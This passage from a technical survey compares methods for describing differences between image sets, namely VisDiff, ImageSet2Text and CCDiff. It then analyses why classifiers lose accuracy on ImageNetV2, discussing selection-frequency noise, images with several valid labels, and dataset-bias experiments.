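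The feature-based proposer also subtracts one averaged image vector from another, and these results suggest that such differences often lack a stable meaning. They don't fully explain the failure with cats and dogs, though. Many of the concepts in the study are cities, countries or abstractions such as "unreasonable", which are hard to photograph, and Gideoni and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the low scores. Cats and dogs should be easier. The proposer would still have a problem even if "cat minus dog" exactly equaled "kitten minus puppy", because it gives the language model only the difference. That difference is a relation between two things, and one would have to add it to a third vector, such as "puppy", to get something with a name.

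### What each part contributes

Dunlap and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of VisDiff to see how much each one matters. Without a ranker, Acc@1 on the hard pairs fell from 61% to 54%, and Acc@5 from 80% to 68%, so most of VisDiff's accuracy on these pairs comes from the proposer. Re-sorting the candidates with either of the two question-answering rankers was worse than leaving them in their original order, with Acc@1 falling to 38% and 31%.

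Accuracy grew little after three rounds and fell when the prompt held more than 20 captions per set. Dunlap and colleagues suggest that it fell because information gets lost in the middle of long prompts. Three rounds of 20 captions per set may not suit larger collections. They cover nearly half of a hard set, which has only 100 images, but far less of a large collection. A small sample is enough when almost every image shows the difference, as in this benchmark, but further rounds could help much more when only a few do.

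With LLaVA-1.5's longer captions, Acc@1 rose from 78% to 84% on the ImageNet pairs but fell from 61% to 51% on the hard pairs. The drop may have occurred because the extra detail makes the relevant word harder to pick out from many irrelevant ones.

Dunlap and colleagues also replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 as the proposer's language model and concluded that stronger reasoning matters, but the evidence is uneven. GPT-4's Acc@1 was seven or eight points higher on the easy and medium pairs, but only one point higher on the hard pairs, where reasoning should matter most. On the ImageNet pairs, it was seven points lower than GPT-3.5's.

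VisDiff scored 61% on the 50 hard pairs, but the same pairs were used to choose its proposer, number of rounds and sample size. It would probably score slightly lower on new pairs that are equally hard.

### Purity: mixing the two sets

In most real comparisons, both sets contain some images of each kind. Dunlap and colleagues imitated this by swapping images between A and B, and called the result the purity of the pair. At 100% purity they swapped nothing. At 0% they swapped half the images, which leaves two sets with the same mixture. The share of images swapped is

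(1 − purity) / 2

so 40% purity means that 30% of the images have changed places. In the yoga example, A would then have 70 pictures of yoga and 30 of meditation, and B the reverse. On the hard pairs, Acc@1 fell from 63% at full purity to 49% at 40% purity. (The 63% comes from a separate experiment with three runs, so it differs slightly from the 61% in the table.)

The modest fall is easier to understand from the effect of swapping on AUROC. On average,

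AUROC after swapping = 0.5 + purity × (AUROC before swapping − 0.5)

For one of the hard pairs, VisDiff's top description was "Cyclists participating in a time trial", with an AUROC of 0.90. At 40% purity, that would fall to about 0.66. Every other candidate's AUROC would move towards 0.5 in the same proportion, so the order would stay the same apart from random variation. Weak differences are affected most, because they can fall below the threshold for statistical significance. A candidate with an AUROC of 0.69 would drop to about 0.58, which is roughly the minimum for passing the t-test with 100 images per set. The same amount of mixing should matter less in larger sets, where the threshold is lower.

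At 0% purity, VisDiff's accuracy was close to zero, as it should be, because the sets no longer differ and the original answer is wrong. VisDiff may still have returned other false descriptions, since these would also score zero. Truetsch and colleagues found that a model that proposed and ranked differences in a single step still gave the original answer for 35% of their driving pairs at 0% purity. The model could presumably recognize two kinds of image in the mixture, though both kinds were equally common in the two sets. High accuracy at very low purity can therefore be a sign of false positives.

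Varying purity is also a weak test of rare differences, because even at 40% purity the correct description applies to about 70% of the target images. A later section covers tests in which only a small share of the images show the difference.

### Failures in captions and in CLIP

In one of the hard pairs, one set shows cupcakes topped with buttercream and the other shows cupcakes topped with fondant. VisDiff's top description was "Cupcakes with coffee frosting", which had an AUROC of 0.69. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the error to generic captions, which don't mention the kind of icing. They suggest writing captioning prompts specific to the subject. That would help a user who already suspects that the icing matters, but such a prompt is harder to write when the difference is entirely unknown.

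Other failures begin in the ranker. Descriptions such as "a plant to the left of the couch" tend to rank too low because CLIP represents location poorly. Newer models of the same type still have this general problem. *CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) tested 22 models that compare image and text vectors as CLIP does. It used 1,776 pairs of captioned images that were nearly identical but differed in one detail, such as a colour, a count or a position. About 200 of the edits changed or swapped positions. A model passed a pair only if both correct matches of image and caption scored higher than both incorrect ones, which would happen one time in six by chance. Across all types of edit, every model performed at or below chance. An object detector is a better way to check a suspected difference in position, because it gives coordinates.

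The size of the sets also suggests that outliers aren't why "Images of seagulls in flight" outranked "birds in flight". With 100 images per set, each image appears in only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairings of an image from A with one from B, so it can change the AUROC by at most 0.01, however extreme its score. An outlier affects the difference between the average scores much more. When Dunlap and colleagues ranked candidates by that difference, accuracy was lower on every part of the benchmark. On the medium pairs, for example, Acc@1 was 69% instead of 75%.

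A single unusual image could still have decided this ranking. The AUROC for seagulls was 0.99, so its lead over "birds in flight" may have been tiny. If the AUROC for "birds in flight" was 0.985, for example, an airplane photograph with a bird in it could reverse their order. Even then, the photograph's effect would depend only on its rank among the images.

CLIP's preference for specific words is a better explanation. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of recognizing a broad class such as "feline". One scored each image against the broad word, and the other took the image's highest score among specific names within the class, such as "lion", "tiger" and "leopard". They measured mean average precision, which is high when images that belong to a class rank above those that don't. For the largest OpenCLIP model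 they tested, it was 33% with the broad words and 75% with the specific names. Specific names did better for 775 of the 820 broad classes. VisDiff's ranker is a still larger OpenCLIP model trained on the same data, LAION-2B. Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the text that accompanies images on the web, where people write "leopard" more often than "feline". *Using Hierarchical Controlled Vocabularies to Understand CLIP Retrieval Failures* (2026) cites earlier research that similarly found more general concepts harder for CLIP to retrieve in image search.

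This doesn't prove that the same preference caused the seagull ranking. Xu and colleagues used the best match among many specific names, while VisDiff scored every bird photograph against only one. Removing the photographs of gulls from A and ranking the two descriptions again would test this directly. If "seagulls" still came first, the ranking could not reflect the number of gulls.

The same tendency appears in other failures that Dunlap and colleagues show. For motorcycles and bicycles, VisDiff's top description was "futuristic motorcycle design" (AUROC 0.99), and for vintage and modern cars it was "woman driving vintage cars" (0.98). Both received half marks because they were too narrow, while "free verse poetry" received full marks with an AUROC of only 0.85. A high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that the details of a description are right. An auditor who reads "woman driving vintage cars"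 should check how many of the images show women before drawing any conclusion about them.

Such a count would also correct the ranking. If the yes-or-no judgments were accurate, "birds in flight" would have a difference score close to 1, and "seagulls in flight" could score no higher than the share of target images that show gulls. The broader description is at least as good by the task's definition.

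### What the benchmark omits

Dunlap and colleagues note that VisDiffBench mostly covers differences in objects, styles and actions, and has none in object position, object size or image quality. Some of these are hard to collect through web search, since a search for a cat to the left of a dog often returns pictures with the cat on the right. Yet a change in camera quality or object size could be what makes a classifier fail on new data.

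Using web search to collect the images may also favour CLIP, because Bing returns images that the web associates with a phrase, much like the pairs in CLIP's training data. Image collections from hospitals or factories have no such link to captions. Dunlap and colleagues warn that the models may not work well in fields they didn't encounter in training, such as biomedical imaging. VisDiff did badly on chest X-rays, as a later section describes.

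Each pair also has one intended difference, which applies to nearly every image in the target set. Real collections usually differ in several ways, and the most useful difference may be much less common than others. Apart from the test at zero purity, every pair has a difference to find, so the scores don't measure how often VisDiff would report a difference between two sets that have none.

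## Two other methods: ImageSet2Text and CCDiff

VisDiff's proposer works from short captions, which often leave out the detail that separates two similar sets. Two later methods get candidate descriptions in other ways. ImageSet2Text asks a model a chain of questions about the images, while CCDiff chooses from a pool of concepts and doesn't need a large language model to find the differences.

### How ImageSet2Text describes a set

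In *ImageSet2Text*, Riccio, Galati and colleagues (2026) describe one set at a time, without a reference set. Their program looks for what most of the images share and stores it as a graph of concepts. Each link in the graph joins a subject, a property and a value, such as "desert", "color" and "gold". The graph starts with the single node "image" and three properties to explore: content, background and style. Each round then adds to it:

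1. Choose a node near the root and a property of it to explore, such as the color of the desert.
2. Have GPT-4o-mini turn this into a question, and put the question to the same model for each of ten random images.
3. Have GPT-4o-mini condense the ten answers into one value ("gold") and suggest properties to explore next, such as shade and brightness.
4. Look up the value in WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, and climb up to two levels, from "gold" to "yellow" to "chromatic color".
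5. Use CLIP to check these values on the whole set, starting with the most general. Keep the most specific one that holds for at least 80% of the images.

A CLIP score alone can't show whether a desert is yellow, so the program compares the scores of several sentences. Supporting sentences use "yellow" or one of WordNet's kinds of yellow, such as gold and gamboge, and opposing sentences use yellow's siblings, such as red and orange. An image counts as yellow if the sentence closest to it is a supporting one. This method also suits CLIP's bias toward specific words.

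However, siblings in WordNet don't always exclude one another. WordNet lists "pachyderm" and "proboscidean" as siblings, but an elephant is both, so a picture of an elephant can count as evidence against either word. Other siblings, such as peach and nectarine, look too similar for CLIP to distinguish. Riccio and colleagues estimate that the first problem affects 1.49% of cases and the second about 2%. Words with several meanings may cause further errors. In the first version of the paper, Riccio, Galati and colleagues (2025) show a description that calls stylized dolphins "fish", perhaps because WordNet also lists "dolphin" as the name of a food fish.

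The program stops when it has nothing left to explore or has discarded five rounds in a row. GPT-4o-mini then writes up the graph as a paragraph. In the experiments, the program ran for 10 to 30 rounds, and the graphs for the benchmark's image sets had about ten nodes each.

### From two graphs to a difference

To compare two sets, Riccio and colleagues build a graph for each, convert both graphs to text and give the text to VisDiff's proposer in place of the captions. They keep VisDiff's CLIP ranker unchanged. When they asked for 30 differences in one request, the proposals began to lose their meaning, so they made two requests for 15 each.

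Riccio and colleagues tested this on PairedImageSets, the 150 VisDiffBench pairs that come from web searches. The table gives Acc@1 and Acc@5 in percent.

| Proposer's input | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (VisDiff) | 88 / 99 | 75 / 86 | 61 / 80 |
| Graphs (ImageSet2Text) | 90 / 99 | 77 / 89 | 66 / 82 |

The graphs did better in five of the six comparisons and tied in the other, but the gains are small. Each level has 50 pairs, so the largest gain, five percentage points on the hard pairs, amounts to two and a half marks out of 50. The six comparisons are also not independent, because Acc@1 and Acc@5 come from the same pairs.

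The experiment doesn't show that the graph caused the gains. GPT-4o-mini is newer than BLIP-2, which writes VisDiff's captions, and it is also given more of the images. With 100 images per set, VisDiff's three samples of 20 cover on average about half of a set, while the 10 to 30 samples of ten given to GPT-4o-mini cover between 65% and 96%. A fairer test would give VisDiff captions written by GPT-4o-mini for the same number of images.

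A smaller experiment isolates the graph's effect better. On 15 of the pairs, Acc@1 was 67% when the language model came up with the general, supporting and contradicting concepts itself, 77% when WordNet supplied them, and 90% when the program also kept its findings in a graph instead of rewriting a paragraph after every round. Adding a grammatical parser brought the score back down to 67%. The step from 67% to 77% is only one and a half marks out of 15. The 90% was probably partly luck, because Riccio and colleagues chose the final version partly on these results, and its Acc@1 over all 150 pairs was 78%.

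Riccio and colleagues also tested six pairs of image sets that Dunlap and colleagues had published as failures of VisDiff, and reported better descriptions for five. This is weak evidence because they chose pairs on which VisDiff had failed, and even a second run of VisDiff might have done better on some of them.

The 80% rule could miss differences outside this benchmark. If images were swapped between the yoga set (A) and the meditation set (B) until each was a 70/30 mixture (40% purity), neither activity would reach 80% in either set. If CLIP judged every image correctly, both graphs would have to use a broader concept, such as exercise, and the proposer would have almost no difference to find. The rule would also miss a feature that appears in 60% of A and never in B, which is a very large difference by the task's definition. VisDiff can still find such differences, because its captions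 describe individual images. Fundación ONCE, a Spanish accessibility organization that advised on the project, suggested that the program should detect distinct groups within a set, since real collections are often mixed.

### Tests of the descriptions themselves

Riccio and colleagues also tested the descriptions of single sets. They collected 116 groups of web photographs that shared a caption and 105 groups of paintings that shared a style and genre, and in some cases an artist. They shortened each description to one sentence and compared it with the known caption using seven measures. ImageSet2Text had the best average rank on both the photographs (2.50, with the runner-up at 4.31) and the paintings (7.57, with the runner-up at 8.36). Its average rank on the paintings still means that several methods beat it on a typical measure.

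The absolute scores in the 2025 version are less impressive. GPT-4o-mini judged ImageSet2Text's sentence equivalent to the known caption for 34.5% of the photograph groups and 24.8% of the painting groups, compared with 30.2% and 20.8% for the best alternatives. GPT-4o-mini had also answered the questions about the images. Another measure favours ImageSet2Text because it scores captions with the same CLIP model that had checked the concepts.

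In a more independent study, 198 people saw 16 images from a set beside a description and rated the description from 1 to 5. ImageSet2Text's descriptions averaged 4.29 for clarity and 4.06 for detail, but only 3.76 for accuracy. The control descriptions scored far lower, but Riccio and colleagues had made them bad on purpose, for example by writing about the wrong subject. The ratings show that people found ImageSet2Text's descriptions readable and mostly right, but not whether they were better than another method's.

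### Canonical correlation analysis

CCDiff, which Bisht and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method from the 1930s. In its usual form, CCA finds what two groups of measurements have in common. For example, if the same students take several mathematics tests and several language tests, CCA finds a weighted sum of the mathematics scores and a weighted sum of the language scores that correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds the next-best pair of sums that are uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The correlation within each pair is called a canonical correlation.

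The two groups of tests can be matched by student, but the images in A have no such counterparts in B. *Unsupervised Correlation Analysis* (2018) notes that all CCA algorithms at the time needed such matches between the two data sources. A closely related geometric version doesn't need them because it compares the directions in which two sets of vectors point. *Discriminative extended canonical correlation analysis for pattern set matching* (2013) applies this version to sets that can differ in size. *CDPA* (2019), a paper on the common and distinctive patterns of two datasets, says the two versions are essentially the same except for how they measure the angle between vectors.

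The geometric version compares all the directions that can be made by adding multiples of A's vectors with those made the same way from B's. It picks the pair, one from A and one from B, with the smallest angle between them. The cosine of that angle is the first canonical correlation. Each later pair must be at right angles to the earlier ones.

For a small example, suppose that A shows dogs in a park and B shows cats in a park, and that the vectors have only three coordinates:

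A: park = (1, 0, 0), dog = (0, 1, 0)
B: park = (1, 0, 0), cat = (0, 0.6, 0.8)

The vectors for dog and cat overlap because both animals are pets. The closest match is park with park, which has a cosine of 1. A has only the dog direction left at right angles to park, and B has only the cat direction. Their cosine is 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, so the canonical correlations are 1 and 0.6.

Most applications of CCA keep the high correlations. *SCoCCA* (2026), for example, applies CCA to matching image and text vectors to build a dictionary of concepts. Bisht and colleagues instead look for low correlations, because a direction in A with no close match in B is something that B lacks. In the example, the low correlation leads to dog and cat as two separate vectors, each with a name, whereas VisDiff's feature-based proposer produces a "dog minus cat" vector that has no name.

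A low correlation can also come from trivial details. Suppose one picture in A includes a kite and one in B includes a bench, and the vectors for kite and bench are at right angles to each other and to all the others. Kite and bench then form a third pair with a correlation of 0, lower than the 0.6 for dog and cat, even though each appears in only one picture. Bisht and colleagues therefore rank concepts by a score that balances low correlation against how representative a concept is of its own set, which should put "dog" above "kite".

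The angles also don't depend on how often something appears. If 30% of the images in A and 10% of those in B show dogs, both sets contain the dog direction and its correlation is 1, even though "dogs" is a valid difference. With enough images, every canonical correlation could be 1. The CLIP vectors in ImageSet2Text have 1,280 coordinates, so a varied set of 1,280 or more such vectors can usually be combined to make any direction, and two sets like this would have no canonical correlations below 1. A method based on CCA therefore has to narrow down the directions before comparing them.

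### What CCDiff does with it

CCDiff first assembles a shared pool of candidate concepts, either from a vocabulary for the field or from the output of a small captioning model. It then narrows the pool to concepts specific to each set before applying inverse CCA and ranking the results.

Bisht and colleagues report that CCDiff matches or exceeds the results of methods based on large language models, while running more than twice as fast and using no LLM tokens. They tested it on VisDiffBench, MetaShift (which Zhu and colleagues used for GSCLIP) and the chest X-rays of MIMIC-CXR. If CCDiff can match VisDiff's accuracy without GPT-4, that would mean the differences in VisDiffBench take little reasoning to find. This is plausible, since most of the benchmark's answers name a familiar object, activity or style. VisDiff does badly on chest X-rays, so a method can exceed it there and still be of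 little use to a radiologist.

The speedup probably depends on the size of the sets. Removing a step doubles the speed only if that step took half the time. The time VisDiff spends on captions and requests to GPT-4 doesn't grow with the number of images, but the time it spends encoding them does. At 12 images a second, the rate Riccio and colleagues assume for one graphics card, encoding two benchmark sets of 100 images each takes 17 seconds, and encoding a million images takes 23 hours. If CCDiff also encodes every image, it would be barely faster than VisDiff on the largest collections, though it would still use fewer tokens.

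### Fixed and open vocabularies

With a fixed pool of concepts, an auditor also gets the same result each time from the same images, and other people can read the list of concepts tested. Negative results are more informative too. If "pacemaker" is in the pool and scores about the same for two sets of X-rays, the auditor has some evidence that pacemakers are about equally common in both. With VisDiff, pacemakers may be missing from the results only because GPT-4 never proposed them.

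Choosing the pool of concepts before looking at the images also avoids the bias from VisDiff's reuse of images. CCDiff has this advantage when its concepts come from an existing vocabulary, but not when a captioning model generates them from the images being compared.

The drawback of a fixed pool is that the method can't identify a concept outside it. *On Large Multimodal Models as Open World Image Classifiers* (2025) makes the same point about image classification, where a list of categories fixed in advance becomes restrictive as new ones emerge. The missing concept may be the one an auditor needs to find. For example, a list of known diseases won't include a strip of tape that one hospital leaves on its X-rays. The ranker will still put some concept first, so if one set of street scenes is overexposed and the pool contains "snow" but no term for exposure, "snow" could rank highest.

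A language model could propose "overexposed photographs", but it can also propose things that aren't in the images. Riccio and colleagues report that their program's language model was prone to hallucinate when it generated the competing concepts without WordNet. A ranker removes many hallucinations, but a doubtful detail can survive, as in "woman driving vintage cars".

An auditor can use both a fixed list and a language model. The list suits features that people already have reason to worry about, such as patients' age or the make of the scanner. The model can then search for differences that nobody thought to list, and the auditor can add any that pass an independent check to the list for the next audit.

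## ImageNet compared with its replication, ImageNetV2

The standard version of ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and for years researchers compared classifiers by their accuracy on its 50,000 validation images. After such repeated use, researchers may end up tuning their models to those particular images. To find out whether this had happened, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 images, ten per class (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They followed the original procedure closely: they searched Flickr, the photo-sharing site that had supplied nearly all the validation images, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to select the photographs that showed the right object.

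Nearly every model Recht and colleagues tested lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. (CLIP, released in 2021, loses less than a comparable ResNet classifier, as a later section describes.) Chance can't explain such a drop, since the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point. Tuning to the old images is also an unlikely cause, because it should have hurt the newest models most. Instead, the better models lost slightly less, and the ranking of models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images are slightly harder but could not tell why. They suggested looking for a "succinct description of the difference" between the two sets, which VisDiff is designed to produce.

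### What VisDiff found

Dunlap and colleagues ran VisDiff with ImageNetV2 as the target set and ImageNet as the reference set. The top description was "photos taken from Instagram". They then ran it on each of the 1,000 classes separately. These were among the highest-scoring results:

| Class | More true of ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|
| Dining table | People posing for a picture |
| Palace | East Asian architecture |
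| Wig | Close up views of dolls |
| Pier | Body of water at night |
| Hand-held computer | Apps like Twitter and Whatsapp |

For "horizontal bar", the gymnastics apparatus, the descriptions included "men's gymnastics events" and "London 2012 Olympics".

Dunlap and colleagues suggest that the upload dates explain both the Instagram description and the loss of accuracy. ImageNetV2's photographs are newer, and Instagram grew from 50 million users in 2012 to 300 million in 2014. This explanation requires that ImageNetV2 has more Instagram-style photographs, that the dates are the reason, and that these photographs lower the models' accuracy. The evidence for these three claims is very different.

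### Ten images per class

The class-level results need particular caution because each run had only about ten ImageNetV2 images. VisDiff's proposer normally samples 20 images from each set, so here it could sample the whole target set in every round. The ranker then scored the candidates on the same images because there were no others.

If one in ten dining-table photographs on Flickr showed people posing, and this share never changed, a random ten would still include four or more such photographs 1.3% of the time. If each of 1,000 classes had one feature that common, about 13 would reach four or more by chance. Real classes have many features, and GPT-4 looks for the ones that stand out. With about 30 candidates per class and no correction for multiple tests, 1,000 runs would produce about 1,500 false positives on average even if the two datasets did not differ, and the reuse of images would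 add more. The table above lists results with the highest scores, which chance is most likely to have inflated.

Dunlap and colleagues looked at the photographs and found that they do show the men's high bar event in London, so the Olympics result is not a false positive in this sense. But it may reflect the search procedure more than photographs of the period. When Recht and colleagues had Flickr sort its results by upload date, they noticed that events such as the 2012 Olympics filled the "horizontal bar" class with similar pictures. They removed near-duplicates, but different pictures of one event could remain.

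No single class can explain much of the accuracy drop either. Each class has ten images, or 0.1% of the test set, so getting every horizontal bar image wrong would lower a model's overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The unused photographs from the same searches would allow a better check. Recht and colleagues downloaded 208,145 candidates, about 208 per class, although many were unsuitable. Someone could measure what share of the unused dining-table photographs show people posing and compare it with the share in ImageNet.

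### Style, dates and accuracy

The description of the whole dataset rests on 10,000 target images, so it doesn't have this problem, but it has others. ImageNetV2's photographs came from Flickr, so "photos taken from Instagram" can't be literally true. CLIP presumably responds to a certain look, perhaps colour filters or casual pictures of people. Dunlap and colleagues report neither an AUROC for the description nor a human count of such photographs. They also describe the reference set as all of ImageNet's images. If that includes the training images, some of the difference could come from their sources, because ImageNet's makers collected them through Google and other search engines as well as Flickr. As an independent check, people could sort a few hundred photographs from ImageNetV2 and ImageNet's validation set by style, without knowing which set each came from.

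The evidence on dates is much firmer because ImageNetV2's metadata provides an independent check. Dunlap and colleagues found that 72% of its images were uploaded in 2012–2013 and 28% in 2013–2014. They date ImageNet's images to before 2012 in one place and to 2010 or earlier in another, but ImageNetV2 is newer in either case.

It also agrees with what Recht and colleagues had already reported. They searched for images uploaded in the year starting July 11, 2012, the day after ImageNet's final release for that year's competition, because ImageNet might have used up the good photographs from earlier years. They added a second year of uploads for classes that were still short of images. They expected this shift in time to have only a small effect.

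Newer photographs do not necessarily differ in style, however, and a difference in style could have other causes, such as the order of Flickr's search results or the workers' choices. Some class-level findings, such as WhatsApp on a hand-held computer, are plausible signs of a later photograph, but others, such as a doll in a wig, are not.

The claim about accuracy is a conjecture that Dunlap and colleagues did not test. They did not measure whether models do worse on Instagram-style photographs, or on newer ones. An experiment by Recht and colleagues suggests that dates are not the main cause. For each photograph, they calculated the selection frequency, the share of workers who selected it as showing the right object. They then drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates:

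| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match ImageNet's selection frequencies (the usual ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At random from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten with the highest frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets come from the same searches, but average accuracy varies by 14 points between them. A test set of newer photographs can even be easier than ImageNet. The photographs' dates could still account for a few points, since picking the easiest photographs might hide a small effect of age.

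### Noise in the selection frequency

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the photographs in the usual ImageNetV2 are harder to recognize than those in ImageNet, even though their average selection frequencies are similar (0.73 for ImageNetV2 and 0.71 for ImageNet). Only about ten workers judged each photograph, so the measurements were noisy and an unclear photograph could get a high score by luck. Unclear photographs are more common in the raw Flickr search results used for ImageNetV2 than in ImageNet, whose makers had already filtered out most of them.

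For example, suppose 90% of all workers would select a clear photograph and 60% would select an unclear one. Ten workers judge each photograph, and the researcher looks at the photographs that exactly eight workers selected.

| 1,000 photographs from | Clear | Unclear | Clear, with 8 of 10 votes | Unclear, with 8 of 10 votes | Average true frequency of those with 8 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
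| ImageNet | 800 | 200 | 155 | 24 | 86% |
| Flickr search results | 200 | 800 | 39 | 97 | 69% |

If a researcher matches ImageNet photographs with eight votes to Flickr photographs with eight votes, the Flickr photographs will be harder to recognize on average, even though the equal votes make the two seem equally clear.

More workers per photograph would reduce the bias. In a simple model that Engstrom and colleagues use, the true selection frequencies in the new set are a mixture of ImageNet's and Flickr's, and

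ImageNet's share of the mixture = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of workers per photograph and k is a constant that is larger when the true frequencies in the Flickr pool vary less. If k is 4, ImageNet's share is 71% with ten workers and 91% with 40.

Engstrom and colleagues tested the idea by having 40 new workers judge each photograph. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2 had previously been slightly higher. Both figures were higher than before, probably because the new workers had been screened. The bias also appears in the original data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original workers per photograph instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise were the cause.

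Engstrom and colleagues then estimated how accurate the models would be on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies matched ImageNet's. The average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, with a margin of error of 1.5. Noise in the selection frequency accounts for about 8.1 points, or 69% of the drop. The figure depends on the statistical method, and another correction left a gap of 4.6 points. They mention several possible causes of the remainder, including differences between workers and a real change in the photographs.

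This account has much better support than the one about Instagram, because new measurements confirmed a prediction based on it. Dunlap and colleagues cite the paper for revealing a difference between the datasets, but they write that the reasons for the drop remain unclear, and they do not discuss the 8.1 points. Both accounts could still be partly right. Noise explains how harder photographs got into the set, but not what makes them hard. If workers find Instagram-style photographs harder to recognize, such photographs could account for some of the 8.1 points, and they would be in the set because of the noisy selection, not only because of their dates.

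### Photographs with several correct labels

Later research examined ImageNet's labels. A photograph of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but only one label counts as correct. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that accuracy is about ten percentage points lower on ImageNet photographs that show several objects, and that the difference nearly disappears if naming any of the objects counts as correct.

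Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that photographs with more than one valid label explain much of the drop on ImageNetV2. By their count, about 48% of its photographs have more than one valid label, compared with about 16% in ImageNet. When only one label per photograph was accepted, the 315 models they tested scored 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet. When any valid label counted, the drop was 0 to 11 points, and 78 models lost less than one point. The drop was 0 to 6 points on a third measure, which also checks whether a model finds the other valid labels and gives equal weight to each group of photographs with the same number of labels. The paper concludes that models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2, but these results don't fully support that, since most models still show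 a gap.

The main weakness is that the labels for the two datasets come from different projects. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku and colleagues, 2024) supplied those for ImageNetV2 and found more than two valid labels for 24% of the photographs. If that project applied labels more liberally, it would exaggerate the difference between the datasets and make it easier for a model's answer on ImageNetV2 to count as correct. The paper cites an earlier study by Shankar and colleagues (2020), which labelled 1,000 photographs from each dataset by hand and found several valid labels for 34.4% of the ImageNetV2 sample and 30.0% of the ImageNet sample.

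If a model loses ten points on photographs with several labels, a gap of 32 percentage points in how common they are would lower its overall accuracy by about 3.2 points, while a gap of 4.4 percentage points would lower it by only 0.4. Neither figure can simply be added to the 8.1 points from noisy selection, because workers may also be less likely to select a photograph in which the named object is one of many.

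### An experiment that could decide

A first step would be to measure how much Instagram-style photographs could matter. If models do equally well on each style in both datasets, then

points of the drop due to style = (share in ImageNetV2 − share in ImageNet) × (accuracy on other photographs − accuracy on Instagram-style photographs)

with the shares written as fractions. Suppose that people judged 20% of ImageNetV2 and 5% of ImageNet to be in this style, and that models were 20 points less accurate on such photographs. Style would then account for 0.15 × 20 = 3 points. To account for the whole 11.7 points, accuracy on those photographs would have to be 78 points lower, which is hardly plausible.

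Separating style from date would require new photographs. A researcher could run the same Flickr searches for a period before July 2012 and a period after it, sort the results the same way, and show both groups to the same workers in random order. The researcher would use half of the workers' judgments to match the groups on selection frequency and the other half to check the match, which avoids the bias that Engstrom and colleagues found. People, not CLIP, would mark which photographs look like Instagram pictures and list every valid label.

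The researcher could then compare accuracy between older and newer photographs of the same style, and between styles within the same period. If newer photographs were harder to classify even when style, selection frequency and number of labels were equal, something else about their date would affect accuracy. If only the Instagram-style photographs were harder to classify, in both periods, date would affect accuracy only to the extent that it made this style more common.

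## Three web-scale datasets, and what captions leave out

"Photos taken from Instagram" may describe part of the difference between ImageNetV2 and ImageNet, but Dunlap and colleagues did not measure how large a part. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) helps estimate how much of the difference between datasets words can describe. It compares three much larger datasets used to train vision models. YFCC contains pictures that users uploaded to Flickr, with little filtering. CC and DataComp contain images from web pages, filtered by criteria such as how well an image matches its caption.

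### Guessing which dataset an image came from

In 2011, Torralba and Efros introduced a test called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier predicts which dataset an image came from. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, no classifier could beat chance. Liu and He (2024) repeated the test with a modern neural network in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*. The network identified the correct dataset for 84.7% of new images from YFCC, CC and DataComp, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

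Like a two-sample test, this result shows that the datasets differ but not how. Zeng and colleagues therefore repeated the test on altered versions of the images that keep only some of the information. For each version, they trained a new classifier on a million images per dataset and tested it on 10,000 others. They trained for less time than Liu and He, so their accuracy on the original images was slightly lower, at 82.0%.

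| What the classifier received | Accuracy | Share of the lead over chance |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% | 100% |
| Reconstructions by an autoencoder, which compresses and restores each image | 77.4% | 91% |
| Contours of objects | 73.2% | 82% |
| Depth maps (estimated distance of each pixel) | 73.1% | 82% |
| Segmentation maps (a colour for each of 150 kinds of object or surface) | 69.8% | 75% |
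| Long captions | 66.1% | 67% |
| Short captions | 63.8% | 63% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% | 31% |

The captions came from LLaVA-1.5, which wrote one sentence or one paragraph per image. The last column gives each result's lead over chance as a share of the lead for original images. A classifier that read only the long captions kept (66.1 − 33.3) / (82.0 − 33.3), or 67%, of that lead, so words can carry much of what distinguishes the datasets.

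A method that reads only captions, as VisDiff's proposer does, can't report differences that the captions leave out. Some of these differences would be easy to describe. YFCC's images, for example, are darker on average than those in the other two datasets. Zeng and colleagues found this by averaging pixel values, but GPT-4 could propose "dark photographs" only if the captions mentioned darkness. Other differences have no obvious name. When Zeng and colleagues cut the images into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffled the patches, the network still identified the correct dataset about 80% of the time.

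### Limits of the comparison

The 16-point gap between long captions and original images is only a rough measure of what captions lose. A text model classified the captions and an image network classified everything else, so the difference in classifiers could account for part of the gap. Zeng and colleagues tried two other text models, and accuracy changed by less than half a point, which makes a weak text model a less likely cause. They also had an image generator draw a new picture from each short caption and trained the usual image network on the results. It reached 58.1%, but the generator adds errors of its own, so this result doesn't show how much accuracy is lost because of the captions alone.

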